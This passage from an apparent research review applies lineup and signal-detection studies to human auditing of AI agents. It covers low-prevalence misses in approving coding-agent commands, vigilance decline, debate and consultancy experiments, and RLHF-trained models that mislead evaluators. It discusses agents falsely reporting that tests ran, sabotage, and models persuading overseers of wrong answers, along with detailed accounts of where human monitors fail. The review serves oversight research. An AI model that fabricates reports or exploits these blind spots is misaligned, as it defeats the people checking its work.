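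Signal detection theory implies a greater loss of correct identifications, because some witnesses who seem to be guessing have a faint but real memory of the culprit. The data from Ayala, Smith and Wells allow a rough estimate of that loss and of the effect of a "not sure" option. If every witness with a confidence of 60 or less had answered "not sure" to the simultaneous lineup, false identifications would have dropped from 6.8% to 2.1%, and correct ones from 64% to 46%. With equal numbers of guilty and innocent suspects, the chance that an identified suspect was guilty would have risen from 90% to 96%. Koriat and Goldsmith's students likewise gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones when they could skip general-knowledge questions. Real witnesses might use the option differently, since some who would otherwise pick nobody would also choose "not sure", which would usefully separate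 doubt from a firm belief that the culprit is absent.

Even witnesses who hear the warning often guess when they saw the crime poorly. *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model* (2022) reanalyzed an experiment in which Smith showed people a clear or a degraded video of a suitcase theft and warned all of them that the culprit might be absent from the lineup. When the culprit was absent, 25% of those who had seen the clear video picked someone, compared with 53% of those who had seen the degraded video.

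Witnesses seem to know when their evidence is weak, because they rarely express high confidence in it. In the experiment by Ayala, Smith and Wells, a third of the people who saw the crime from 10 feet identified a suspect with high confidence, compared with under 3% at 210 feet. The few confident witnesses at 210 feet were still right about 89% of the time. In another experiment in the 2025 review, where d′ at the longest distance was 0.29, 63% of the confident identifications were right, though there were only 19 of them. Asking for confidence therefore helps police set aside many of the guesses that a warning doesn't prevent.

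### Lineups for AI outputs

Testers can build a lineup by mixing the output or model they want to check with others they know are benign. For example, an auditor could receive one report that may be false and five from jobs whose logs prove that the tests ran. The auditor can pick one report or none. Anthropic's blind audit had a related safeguard, since two of its five models were benign.

Some of the sets must have no false report, and the auditors must know that this can happen. Otherwise the test becomes forced choice, which can't measure how often auditors would accuse an honest agent. If the testers plant the false reports themselves, they know which sets have none and can compute a false-alarm rate from those sets. The order of the reports should be random, because *Lineup position affects guessing-based selection but not culprit-presence detection* (2024) found that position influences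 guesses in both kinds of lineup.

Fillers are most useful when nobody knows the truth about the suspect report. Suppose auditors examine 200 sets of six reports, each containing one suspect report from real work and five fillers. They pick the suspect report in 60 sets, a filler in 50, and nothing in 90. That averages 10 picks per filler position, so at most about 10 of the 60 accusations against suspect reports are likely to be wrong. The testers can estimate this without investigating any of the accusations. They know that every filler pick is an error, whereas in ordinary review a false accusation may look like a correct one until someone checks it.

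The estimate fails if honest suspect reports look worse than the fillers. Critics raised this objection about Houston. This could easily happen if a monitoring program selected the suspect reports because they looked odd. Testers would then need fillers that the same program had flagged but that later proved honest.

Police researchers check whether a lineup is fair by showing it to people who never saw the crime and asking them to guess who the suspect is. In a fair lineup of six, a sixth of them guess correctly. Testers could check their reports the same way, by removing the code and the line about the tests and seeing whether people can still guess which report is the suspect one. Menne and colleagues found that people looking for the odd one out noticed when the suspect's photograph was the only one that hadn't been digitally edited. Witnesses trying to recognize a culprit under ordinary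 instructions were not swayed by this difference. Auditors look for anything unusual, so they are probably more like the first group, and an incidental difference in format could reveal the answer to them.

The fillers shouldn't be near-copies of the suspect report either. *Lineup fairness* found that accuracy declined when the fillers looked very similar to the suspect. Honest reports on comparable jobs would work better than reworded versions of the suspect report. Using fewer fillers would save reading time, but a larger share of blind guesses would then fall on the suspect report. With one filler instead of five, that share would be half instead of a sixth.

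Auditing differs from identifying a suspect in several ways. A witness compares each face with a memory of one particular person, and that memory fades or gets mixed up with the faces in the lineup. An auditor judges whether a report fits a general idea of misbehavior, and can reread the report, inspect the code or run the tests. The interference that may harm witnesses who see one face at a time should therefore matter less for auditors. An auditor can also find proof of misbehavior in a single item, while a witness cannot get proof of guilt from a face.

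Auditors, like eyewitnesses, could still benefit from discounting shared features. If an agent always writes vague reports, an auditor who sees only one may take its vagueness as a sign that the tests never ran. Seeing five honest reports that are just as vague would show the auditor that vagueness is not evidence of this. But comparison could make auditors' judgments worse if an honest report happens to have the features that usually distinguish false ones, as the innocent lookalike in Lindsay and Wells's experiment had the culprit's features.

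Lineups are also designed for at most one culprit. Several reports from the same agent may be false, and an auditor who can pick only one will miss the others. Unlike the police, an auditor also has to worry that a filler without the fault the testers checked for may have another, as Anthropic found when supposedly normal models misbehaved.

Colloff and Wixted's design avoids much of this trouble. Testers can show an auditor one report next to several that they know to be honest, label the honest ones, and ask for a verdict only on the unlabeled one. The auditor has something to compare it with but no guarantee that anything is wrong, and can judge the next report separately. To learn whether the examples help, testers would give other auditors the same reports without the examples. If the examples raise the hit rate without raising the false-alarm rate, an employer could also supply them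 in everyday review.

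## Should a test match how rare and unexpected misbehavior is?

Testers have good reasons to plant many targets and tell auditors what to look for. Each target yields a data point, so a few dozen auditors can produce a precise score in an afternoon. In real work, however, misbehavior is rare and comes without warning. A developer may approve hundreds of harmless actions by a coding agent before a dangerous one comes up, and may be thinking about something else when it does.

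Critics of tests in which misbehavior is common argue that real overseers never work under such conditions. Defenders reply that a realistic test would need a very large number of items to include even a few cases of misbehavior, and that rarity changes people's caution more than their ability to detect it.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command, and the user approves or blocks it. This is a yes/no task in which dangerous commands are the targets. Two data sets from 2026 differ widely on how well people do it.

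Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 testers whom a research vendor paid to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The block rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

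scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports the results of a public browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. The average player caught 66% of the threats.

| | Anthropic's study | Browser game |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,053 paid testers | Volunteers, in over 40,000 runs |
| Decisions analyzed | One per person | Over 409,000 |
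| What they expected | An evaluation of some kind | Threats among the commands |
| Dangerous commands | One per session | About 34% of commands |
| Main task | Coding | Approving or denying commands |
| Dangerous commands blocked | 13.6% | 66% |
| Overall false-alarm rate | Not reported | Not reported |

The players' hit rate was nearly five times the testers', but the groups differed in too many ways to attribute the gap to rarity or warning alone. Each prompt interrupted the testers' other work, while the players had nothing else to do. The players chose to play a game about spotting bad commands, and some came from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They lost points for both kinds of error, whereas the testers had little to lose by approving a bad command because they were not working on their own projects. Time pressure, however, probably made the task harder for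 the players.

The commands also differed, which can greatly affect how often people miss a threat. In the game, the miss rate ranged from 12% to 35% across four categories of threat. But harder commands are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because players caught even the threat they missed most often 35% of the time. That is more than twice as often as the testers caught a command that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous.

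The game's average also combines players who performed very differently. About 7% approved every command, while 35% caught every threat. Only 21% caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands, so many of the players who caught every threat also blocked too many safe commands. A run averaged about ten commands, with three or four threats, so catching every threat in one run isn't strong evidence of skill.

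### What a hit rate of 13.6% implies

To estimate the testers' sensitivity, we need to know how often they blocked safe prompts, which Anthropic didn't report. It did report that ordinary users reject 3% of permission prompts. If we assume that the testers blocked safe prompts at the same rate, their d′ was z(0.136) − z(0.03) = −1.10 + 1.88, or about 0.8. The standard conversion to paired forced choice then predicts that these testers, who let through 86% of dangerous commands, would pick the dangerous command out of a pair about 71% of the time.

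The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users accept 93% of prompts, which would mean they reject 7%.

| Safe prompts blocked (assumed) | d′ | Predicted accuracy in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 81% |
| 3% | 0.8 | 71% |
| 7% | 0.4 | 61% |

Users' rejections are also an imperfect measure of false alarms, because people reject commands for reasons other than danger, and some rejected commands may be dangerous. Users can also object by interrupting the agent instead of rejecting a prompt. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often.

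The players' sensitivity (d′) is just as uncertain. If they blocked 10% of safe commands, it was about 1.7, but if they blocked 30%, it was about 0.9, hardly better than the testers' 0.8. The fivefold difference in hit rates could therefore reflect a large difference in ability or almost none.

Anthropic published its study to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The missing false-alarm rate does little to weaken that comparison. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that a previous version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. Even if the testers had matched that rate, their d′ would have been only about 1.6, compared with 3.9 for a check that blocked 89% of dangerous commands and 0.4% of safe ones. A more important limitation is that the study compared the check with busy people who had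 no warning. Anthropic conceded in the same post that the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists have studied rare targets mainly in visual search, where people look for an item such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. The evidence comes from images rather than AI behavior, but people who approve an AI's commands also see a long run of harmless items with an occasional target.

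Most of the effect seems to come from the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which was not statistically significant. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts in the criterion, so selective publication may have exaggerated the average, but the direction was consistent.

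Some of this caution is sensible, since the optimal-cutoff rule also requires stronger evidence when targets are rare. The caution becomes a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm and people don't adjust for that.

Experts show a similar pattern in their everyday work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session.

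| Setting | Share with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |

All six radiologists in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those cancers weren't too faint to see. The comparison is imperfect because the settings differed in more than prevalence, but the radiologists had more reason to try hard in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

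Caruso and colleagues found that rarity shifted the criterion more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Someone who is repeatedly told that "nothing there" was correct comes to expect to find nothing. Without feedback, the shift is smaller, and it reverses in some categorization tasks, where people who see fewer clear members of a category start to include borderline ones. An auditor who hardly ever sees a fabricated test result might likewise start flagging reports that are merely vague. Overseers of AI seldom find out what they let through, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate how reluctant overseers become to flag misbehavior when it is rare.

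One type of target can also be very rare even when targets in general are not. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If testers plant many false test reports and one case of sabotage, they can learn little from a good overall hit rate about whether auditors catch sabotage.

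Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51% of them, and the majority vote of seven students missed even more. Majority voting amplifies the more common response, so it increases misses when the typical person misses more than half of the targets. If three of Anthropic's testers had voted on each dangerous command, with each independently blocking it 13.6% of the time, the majority would have blocked only about 5%. Blocking a command whenever at least one of the three testers objected would have stopped about 35% of dangerous commands, but also about 9% of safe ones, assuming each tester had a 3% false-alarm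 rate.

### Declining attention

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study resembles a finding from 1948, when Mackworth showed that people watching for occasional signals detect fewer of them as time passes, with a clear decline after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed and finds no agreement on the cause. People may gradually demand stronger evidence, become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or stop paying attention for stretches.

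These explanations are hard to tell apart when false alarms are rare. Suppose testers early in a session blocked 17% of dangerous prompts and 3% of safe ones. If they later approved 70% of prompts without reading them, they would block 5% of dangerous prompts and 0.9% of safe ones. If they read every prompt but had a stricter cutoff for blocking, they would block 5% and 0.5%. Experimenters would need thousands of safe prompts to tell 0.9% from 0.5%. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have approved things quickly from the start, in which case part of the decline would come from a change in which testers were being measured, not from fatigue.

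The cause of the decline matters because changing the instructions or penalties can move a reviewer's cutoff for reporting a problem but won't help a reviewer who has stopped reading. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Inattention may also explain part of the low-prevalence effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and asked them after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. If this is right, some of what looks like caution in the earlier studies is inattention, and asking auditors to be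 less cautious will prevent fewer misses than the theory predicts.

People who oversee AI agents become more careful after something goes wrong, but only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants were more likely to catch a silent defect (a fault that produces no visible error) if it came immediately after a visible failure. This advantage shrank if the agent did one thing correctly in between. In a test where failures are frequent, auditors may therefore stay at a level of alertness that lasts only briefly in ordinary work.

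### Missing what nobody was looking for

Even a common fault is easy to miss if the auditor is looking for something else. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013), 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The last case included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) didn't see it, though eye tracking showed that most of them had looked directly at it.

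A gorilla has no medical significance, so a radiologist who overlooks one may still be very good at finding nodules. But misbehavior matters even when an auditor didn't anticipate it. A developer checking code for bugs could look straight at the claim that the tests passed and overlook it, as the radiologists did with the gorilla. If the radiologists had been asked "Is there a gorilla in this scan?", they would have scored almost perfectly, and the test would not have shown that they could miss something they weren't looking for.

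People who say they noticed nothing unusual may still have picked up some information. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 25,000 people. In the first, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on one trial a red line appeared unexpectedly to the left or right. Afterwards, 29% said they hadn't noticed anything unusual, but 64% of them correctly chose the side where the line had been, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

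In another experiment, Nartker and colleagues also asked people who had been shown no extra object whether they had noticed anything. Of these, 7% said they had, compared with 71% of those who had been shown one. The criterion was 0.45, so people were reluctant to say "yes". Some of the testers who approved a dangerous command might likewise have recognized it as the odd one out if someone had asked them immediately afterwards. Their answers would have come too late to block the command, but would have shown whether they had any useful information.

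### Remedies

Many attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before they answer, showing them which parts of the display they haven't looked at, and splitting the display in half. Having two people search has given mixed results. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes in 2007, and only one improved the detection of rare targets, which was inserting short bursts of trials where targets were common and people received feedback. False alarms also rose.

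Becker and colleagues got the same benefit by planting known targets in the task and telling people afterwards that a target had been present. False alarms stayed at about 2% or less. But the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. When people searched for two letters, they improved mainly at finding the one planted more often. Planting false test reports in a developer's queue might therefore help the developer catch false test reports but not sabotage.

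Airports already use a similar system. It projects images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, tells screeners when they have caught one, and identifies screeners who need more training. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

Feedback can also change people's expectations without changing the real work. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, 20% of the unlabeled cell images were cancerous, and workers also judged practice images that came with the right answer. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice images were cancerous than when 20% were. Asking for a probability instead of a yes/no label also reduced misses, which is another reason to use ratings when targets are rare.

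Changing the question had the largest effect. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments, each with about 40 people. On every trial, participants picked the item that looked most like a target, whether or not a target was present. The researchers could no longer detect a low-prevalence effect. As in forced choice, participants had to pick something, so reluctance to report a target couldn't make them miss one.

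However, Becker and colleagues point out that this method produces a false accusation on every trial without a target. When other researchers tried to fix this by adding a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen item was a target, the low-prevalence effect returned. This suggests that much of the effect arises at the yes/no decision, and that rarity leaves people's ability to pick out the most suspicious item largely intact.

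### When most flags are wrong

When misbehavior is rarer, a smaller share of an auditor's flags are correct, even if rarity has no effect on how well the auditor performs. Suppose an auditor catches 80% of false reports and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, however rare false reports are. This gives a d′ of about 2.5 and a predicted accuracy of 96% at picking the false report from a pair, which is excellent by the standards of most experiments on detecting AI output. The next table shows how often this auditor's flags are correct.

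| Share of reports that are false | Flags per 1,000 reports | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 425 | 94% |
| 10% | 125 | 64% |
| 1% | 58 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 51 | 1.6% |

In a typical test, nearly every flag is correct. When only one report in 1,000 is false, the auditor flags about 50 honest reports for each false one. People who investigate those flags will soon learn to expect honest reports, and may themselves become too reluctant to call a report false. For half of the flags to be correct at this prevalence, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08% with the hit rate unchanged, which requires a d′ of about 4.

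A flag that is probably wrong can still be worth raising if false alarms do little harm. When Anthropic's automated check blocks a safe action, for example, the agent usually finds another way to continue.

Prevalence also varies between stages of the same process. If 1% of the reports the auditor reviews are false, and the auditor passes the flagged ones to a colleague, 14% of the colleague's reports will be false. A further filter would raise the share again. A test with a high share of targets can therefore be realistic for someone who investigates alarms, though not for the person who reviews everything.

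### The case for target-rich tests

Supporters of target-rich tests can point out that realistic tests take far longer. If one report in 1,000 is false, testers need about 50,000 reports to include 50 false ones. At ten minutes each, those reports would take over 8,000 hours to read, or about four years of full-time work. With equal numbers of false and honest reports, the same 50 targets would take about 17 hours. Evans and colleagues considered it prohibitive to have radiologists read thousands of normal scans in a laboratory. Even at 10% prevalence, Dewis and colleagues needed 1,420 searches per person to present 142 targets in a simple letter-search task.

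A smaller realistic test would be too imprecise. If 1% of 1,000 reports were false, an auditor who caught eight of those ten could have a true hit rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

Anthropic got around this by showing each of many people a single target, which gave a hit rate accurate to within about two percentage points. But this design can't show whether any particular tester is good, and it is hard to surprise the same person twice. The sessions also contained safe prompts, so Anthropic could have measured the missing false-alarm rate with little extra work by recording how often testers blocked those prompts.

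A stronger defense than cost is that if rarity changes the criterion but not sensitivity, testers can measure sensitivity with plenty of targets and then calculate the hit rate for a stricter cutoff. As a rough check, the radiologists' laboratory rates give a d′ of about 1.8. At the clinic's false-alarm rate of 20%, this predicts that they would find 83% of the cancers there, but they found 70%. The gap is only six or seven cancers out of 50, so it could be due to chance, but critics would expect a gap in this direction.

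The calculation also leaves out people who have stopped reading or never think to look. Someone who approves a command without reading it isn't judging it against any cutoff, and no measurement of sensitivity can predict how often that will happen. The viewers who picked out a deepfake only after a warning are another example. A target-rich test can therefore show whether people can recognize a kind of misbehavior, and it is an efficient way to compare auditors or tools. But its hit rate probably overstates what the same people would catch in daily work.

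Testers could find out how much of the difference comes from rarity and how much from the lack of warning by varying them separately. They could give four groups the same commands, warn two of the groups about threats, and make threats common for one warned and one unwarned group. The two rare-threat groups would need the most people, since each person would judge only one dangerous command. If 13.6% of unwarned people block that command, testers would need about 530 people in each of these groups for an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 20% among the warned. The two groups would total about 1,060 people, roughly as many as Anthropic hired.

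## Choosing between two answers or judging one: tests of supervising stronger models

An auditor who expects misbehavior and looks carefully can still miss it for lack of knowledge. If an AI presents a chemical analysis or legal argument that the auditor can't follow, a wrong or dishonest answer may look just like a right one. Scalable oversight is researchers' term for the problem of how people can reliably judge the work of an AI that knows more than they do.

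Many experiments on supervising stronger models use paired forced choice, in which judges pick the right answer from two. The questions are mostly about stories or science, and the experimenters supply the wrong answers. The results are therefore direct evidence of how people judge expert arguments, but only indirect evidence of whether they can catch an AI misbehaving.

### Experts who have read the story

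Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, a method in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less knowledgeable judge decides which is right. The method relies on lies being harder to tell convincingly than to refute.

A test of debate needs judges who know less than the debaters, and questions that the testers can grade. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) met both needs with hard comprehension questions about science fiction stories that were hidden from the judge. The stories were around 28,000 characters long. The judge saw a question with two answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. Two people who could read the story, mostly student debaters, each defended one answer. They could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine.

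For comparison, other judges used a format called consultancy, in which they saw two answers but talked to only one expert, who had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of question, with language models as the experts and 21 people as judges. They also measured how well people did with no expert. The table shows how often human judges chose the right answer.

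| Who argues | Michael and colleagues (human experts) | Khan and colleagues (AI experts) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 60% |
| One expert, wrong half the time | 74% | 78% |
| Two experts, one for each answer | 84% | 88% |

The 88% is close to the 89% that people scored on similar questions when they could read the story. Judges in these debates were also right more often when they were more confident. Khan and colleagues found 94% accuracy among the verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, which made up about two-thirds of the total.

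Debate also seems to hold up better than consultancy as the experts become more skilled. Michael and colleagues found that judges rejected 87% of the wrong answers defended by GPT-4 consultants, but only 60% of those defended by human consultants. Khan and colleagues, using AI judges, found that the judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

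### Two answers are not two advocates

Debate and consultancy both offered a choice between two answers, so that choice alone doesn't explain debate's success. They differed in the number of advocates, the people or models who argue for an answer.

The number of advocates and the number of answers to judge can vary separately. If one AI argues that a coding agent ran its tests and another argues that it didn't, there are two advocates but only one answer to judge, the agent's report. A developer who receives two possible fixes for a bug, without any arguments, has two answers and no advocates.

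Consultancy with two answers is effectively a yes/no test of the consultant, because the judge hears one expert and either believes them or picks the other answer. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges rejected 60% of the human consultants who defended a wrong answer. If half of the consultants defended the right answer, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges also rejected about 12% of the consultants who were right. These rates give a d′ of about 1.4.

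In a debate, the judge hears both experts and picks the one who seems right, which makes the task a paired forced choice. For a d′ of 1.4, the standard conversion predicts 84% correct, which is what the judges scored. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the 78% accuracy in consultancy predicts at least 86% in debate, and judges scored 88%.

Hearing a second expert could therefore explain the whole gain, even if the experts' criticism of each other added nothing. The match could also be chance, since the 95% interval around the 84% runs from about 78% to 90%. For Michael and colleagues' AI experts, the same calculation predicts 89% in debate, but judges scored only 78%, no better than their 80% in consultancy. The AI debaters of 2023 were poor at answering each other's arguments and often repeated quotes.

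### Judges who start with the wrong idea

Hiding a story from judges creates an artificial kind of ignorance, because people rarely have strong opinions about a story they haven't read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) instead used little-known facts about science and technology, and recruited judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably misjudge a statement about US policy towards them.

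Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gain is real, but the final score of 57.6% is low. With about 90 judges in the debate condition, it could be the result of guessing, and it isn't significantly higher than the 48.8% after consultancy. The judges improved partly because they started below chance. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised the score to 65.3%.

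*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also considered judges' prior beliefs, using claims about COVID-19. Debate again beat consultancy, and human judges were right 70.1% of the time. These results and those on hidden stories suggest that a second advocate usually helps people, but that accuracy near 90% may depend on debaters being able to quote a source the judge trusts.

### One answer that may be wrong

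Some recent experiments don't guarantee that the judge sees a right answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI model write a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second model, the critic, could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model then judged whether it was correct. Because all the judges were AI models, the experiment is only indirect evidence about people.

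Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of stronger and weaker models. In three, adding the critic led the judge to accept a share of wrong solutions that was 7 to 10 percentage points lower, while it rejected about the same share of correct ones. The critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This fits the idea that a second source of evidence matters more than exchanging rebuttals.

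In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and debate didn't help. The judges in these pairings also checked less themselves when a critic was present. In one of them, the share of correct verdicts that were based on the judge's own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. If people react the same way, a poor critic could make an auditor less careful.

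Two studies of human raters give less encouraging results. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated factuality with various kinds of AI help. Those who saw a debate did no better than unaided raters when the AI's own judgment was right, and no worse when it was wrong. They may have ignored the debates.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's top two answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. The model chose both answers, so apparently both could be wrong. People became much more accurate when the model's preferred answer was right, but not when it was wrong. Seeing two answers from the same model evidently doesn't help people catch errors the way an opponent with a reason to find them does.

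### Models that learn from human approval

In the experiments described so far, testers either told the models what to argue or used models with no particular training to fool the judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model learns from human approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that people like, usually according to an automatic scorer that imitates human judgments. If people can't tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, the model may learn to sound correct without being correct.

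The programming part of the study is a single-item test. Ten students saw one problem and one program, and had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct. They could run it on tests they wrote themselves. They answered on a five-point scale from certainly wrong to certainly correct, with "unsure" in the middle.

In the question-answering part, the 35 evaluators had three minutes with a story, a question, two possible answers, and one model's argument for the answer it had chosen. They also used a five-point scale, from certainty that one answer was right to certainty that the other was. This resembles consultancy, except that the evaluators could read the story and the model chose which answer to defend. Wen and colleagues trained one version of the question-answering model with a general scorer built from public chatbot ratings and another with a scorer built for this task.

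| Task | Answers on offer | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general scorer | Two | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific scorer | Two | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | One | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly got better at the tasks themselves. In programming, the share of wrong programs that evaluators caught fell from about 70% to 52% after training, although they spent slightly longer on each program. Some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, and the code had become harder to read. These rates may overstate how well evaluators did, because Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as a rejection. An evaluator who was unsure about a wrong program therefore got credit for catching it, though in real work the program might have been accepted.

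The evaluators' error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, even though they had the story in front of them and only two answers to choose from. Limiting the choice to two answers doesn't stop a single persuasive advocate from misleading people.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR Blogposts site, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged the training setup. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the automatic scorer was not given the story. The model could earn rewards for plausible answers but had little chance to learn to give correct ones. When they fixed these problems and used a newer model with the general scorer, training raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%.

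In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues reply that many companies cut long texts in training. They also say they hid the story from the scorer on purpose, because real evaluators can't check long texts in the time they have.

The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it weakens the finding about people much less. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, and the evaluators approved more wrong outputs from the trained models, regardless of what made those outputs convincing. The criticism also affects the programming result less, since the code cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions.

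### Deferring to the model

People can also score well with an AI's help without evaluating its answers. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a language model did better than people alone or the model alone. Some questions tested factual knowledge, and others were about long stories that participants didn't have time to read in full.

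On the factual questions, longer conversations were associated with worse answers, which may mean that questioning the model did not expose its mistakes. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise deferred to the model. They found no such pattern for the stories, where participants had no prior knowledge to rely on.

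Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 55%. A model gets 70% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the ones they don't. With this strategy, the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the others, and the team scores 82%, better than either alone. But the person hasn't caught a single error on a question they couldn't already answer, and those are the errors that matter when the AI knows more than its overseer.

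The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. Hard questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern.

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments using questions with two possible answers. The model chose which answer to give, as it would in ordinary use, an arrangement called open consultancy.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions while chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them also read short arguments that the model had written for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less than the model alone. Those who also read the arguments scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone, so the arguments gave them no advantage over copying its answers.

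In the second experiment, 106 freelancers had much more time. Each answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. They gave an initial probability for each answer, saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then spent about 20 minutes per question on online research. Participants knew that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". One group also received six questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

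The guided group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Someone who copied GPT-4 every time would have scored 75%. Subject experts judged that only 39% of the guiding questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer when GPT-4 was wrong.

More worryingly, participants' own research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when they were wrong. When participants found no contradictory evidence, they often took that as support for the model. One wrote about a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what a person already believes.

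Research was still of some use, since confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right. A score near 75% also doesn't prove that people merely deferred to GPT-4. It was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions, so someone who always copied it would score 75% and catch none of its errors. Someone who rejected 6 of the 12 wrong answers and 6 of the 36 right ones would also score 75%, with a d′ of about 1.

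### From two answers to one

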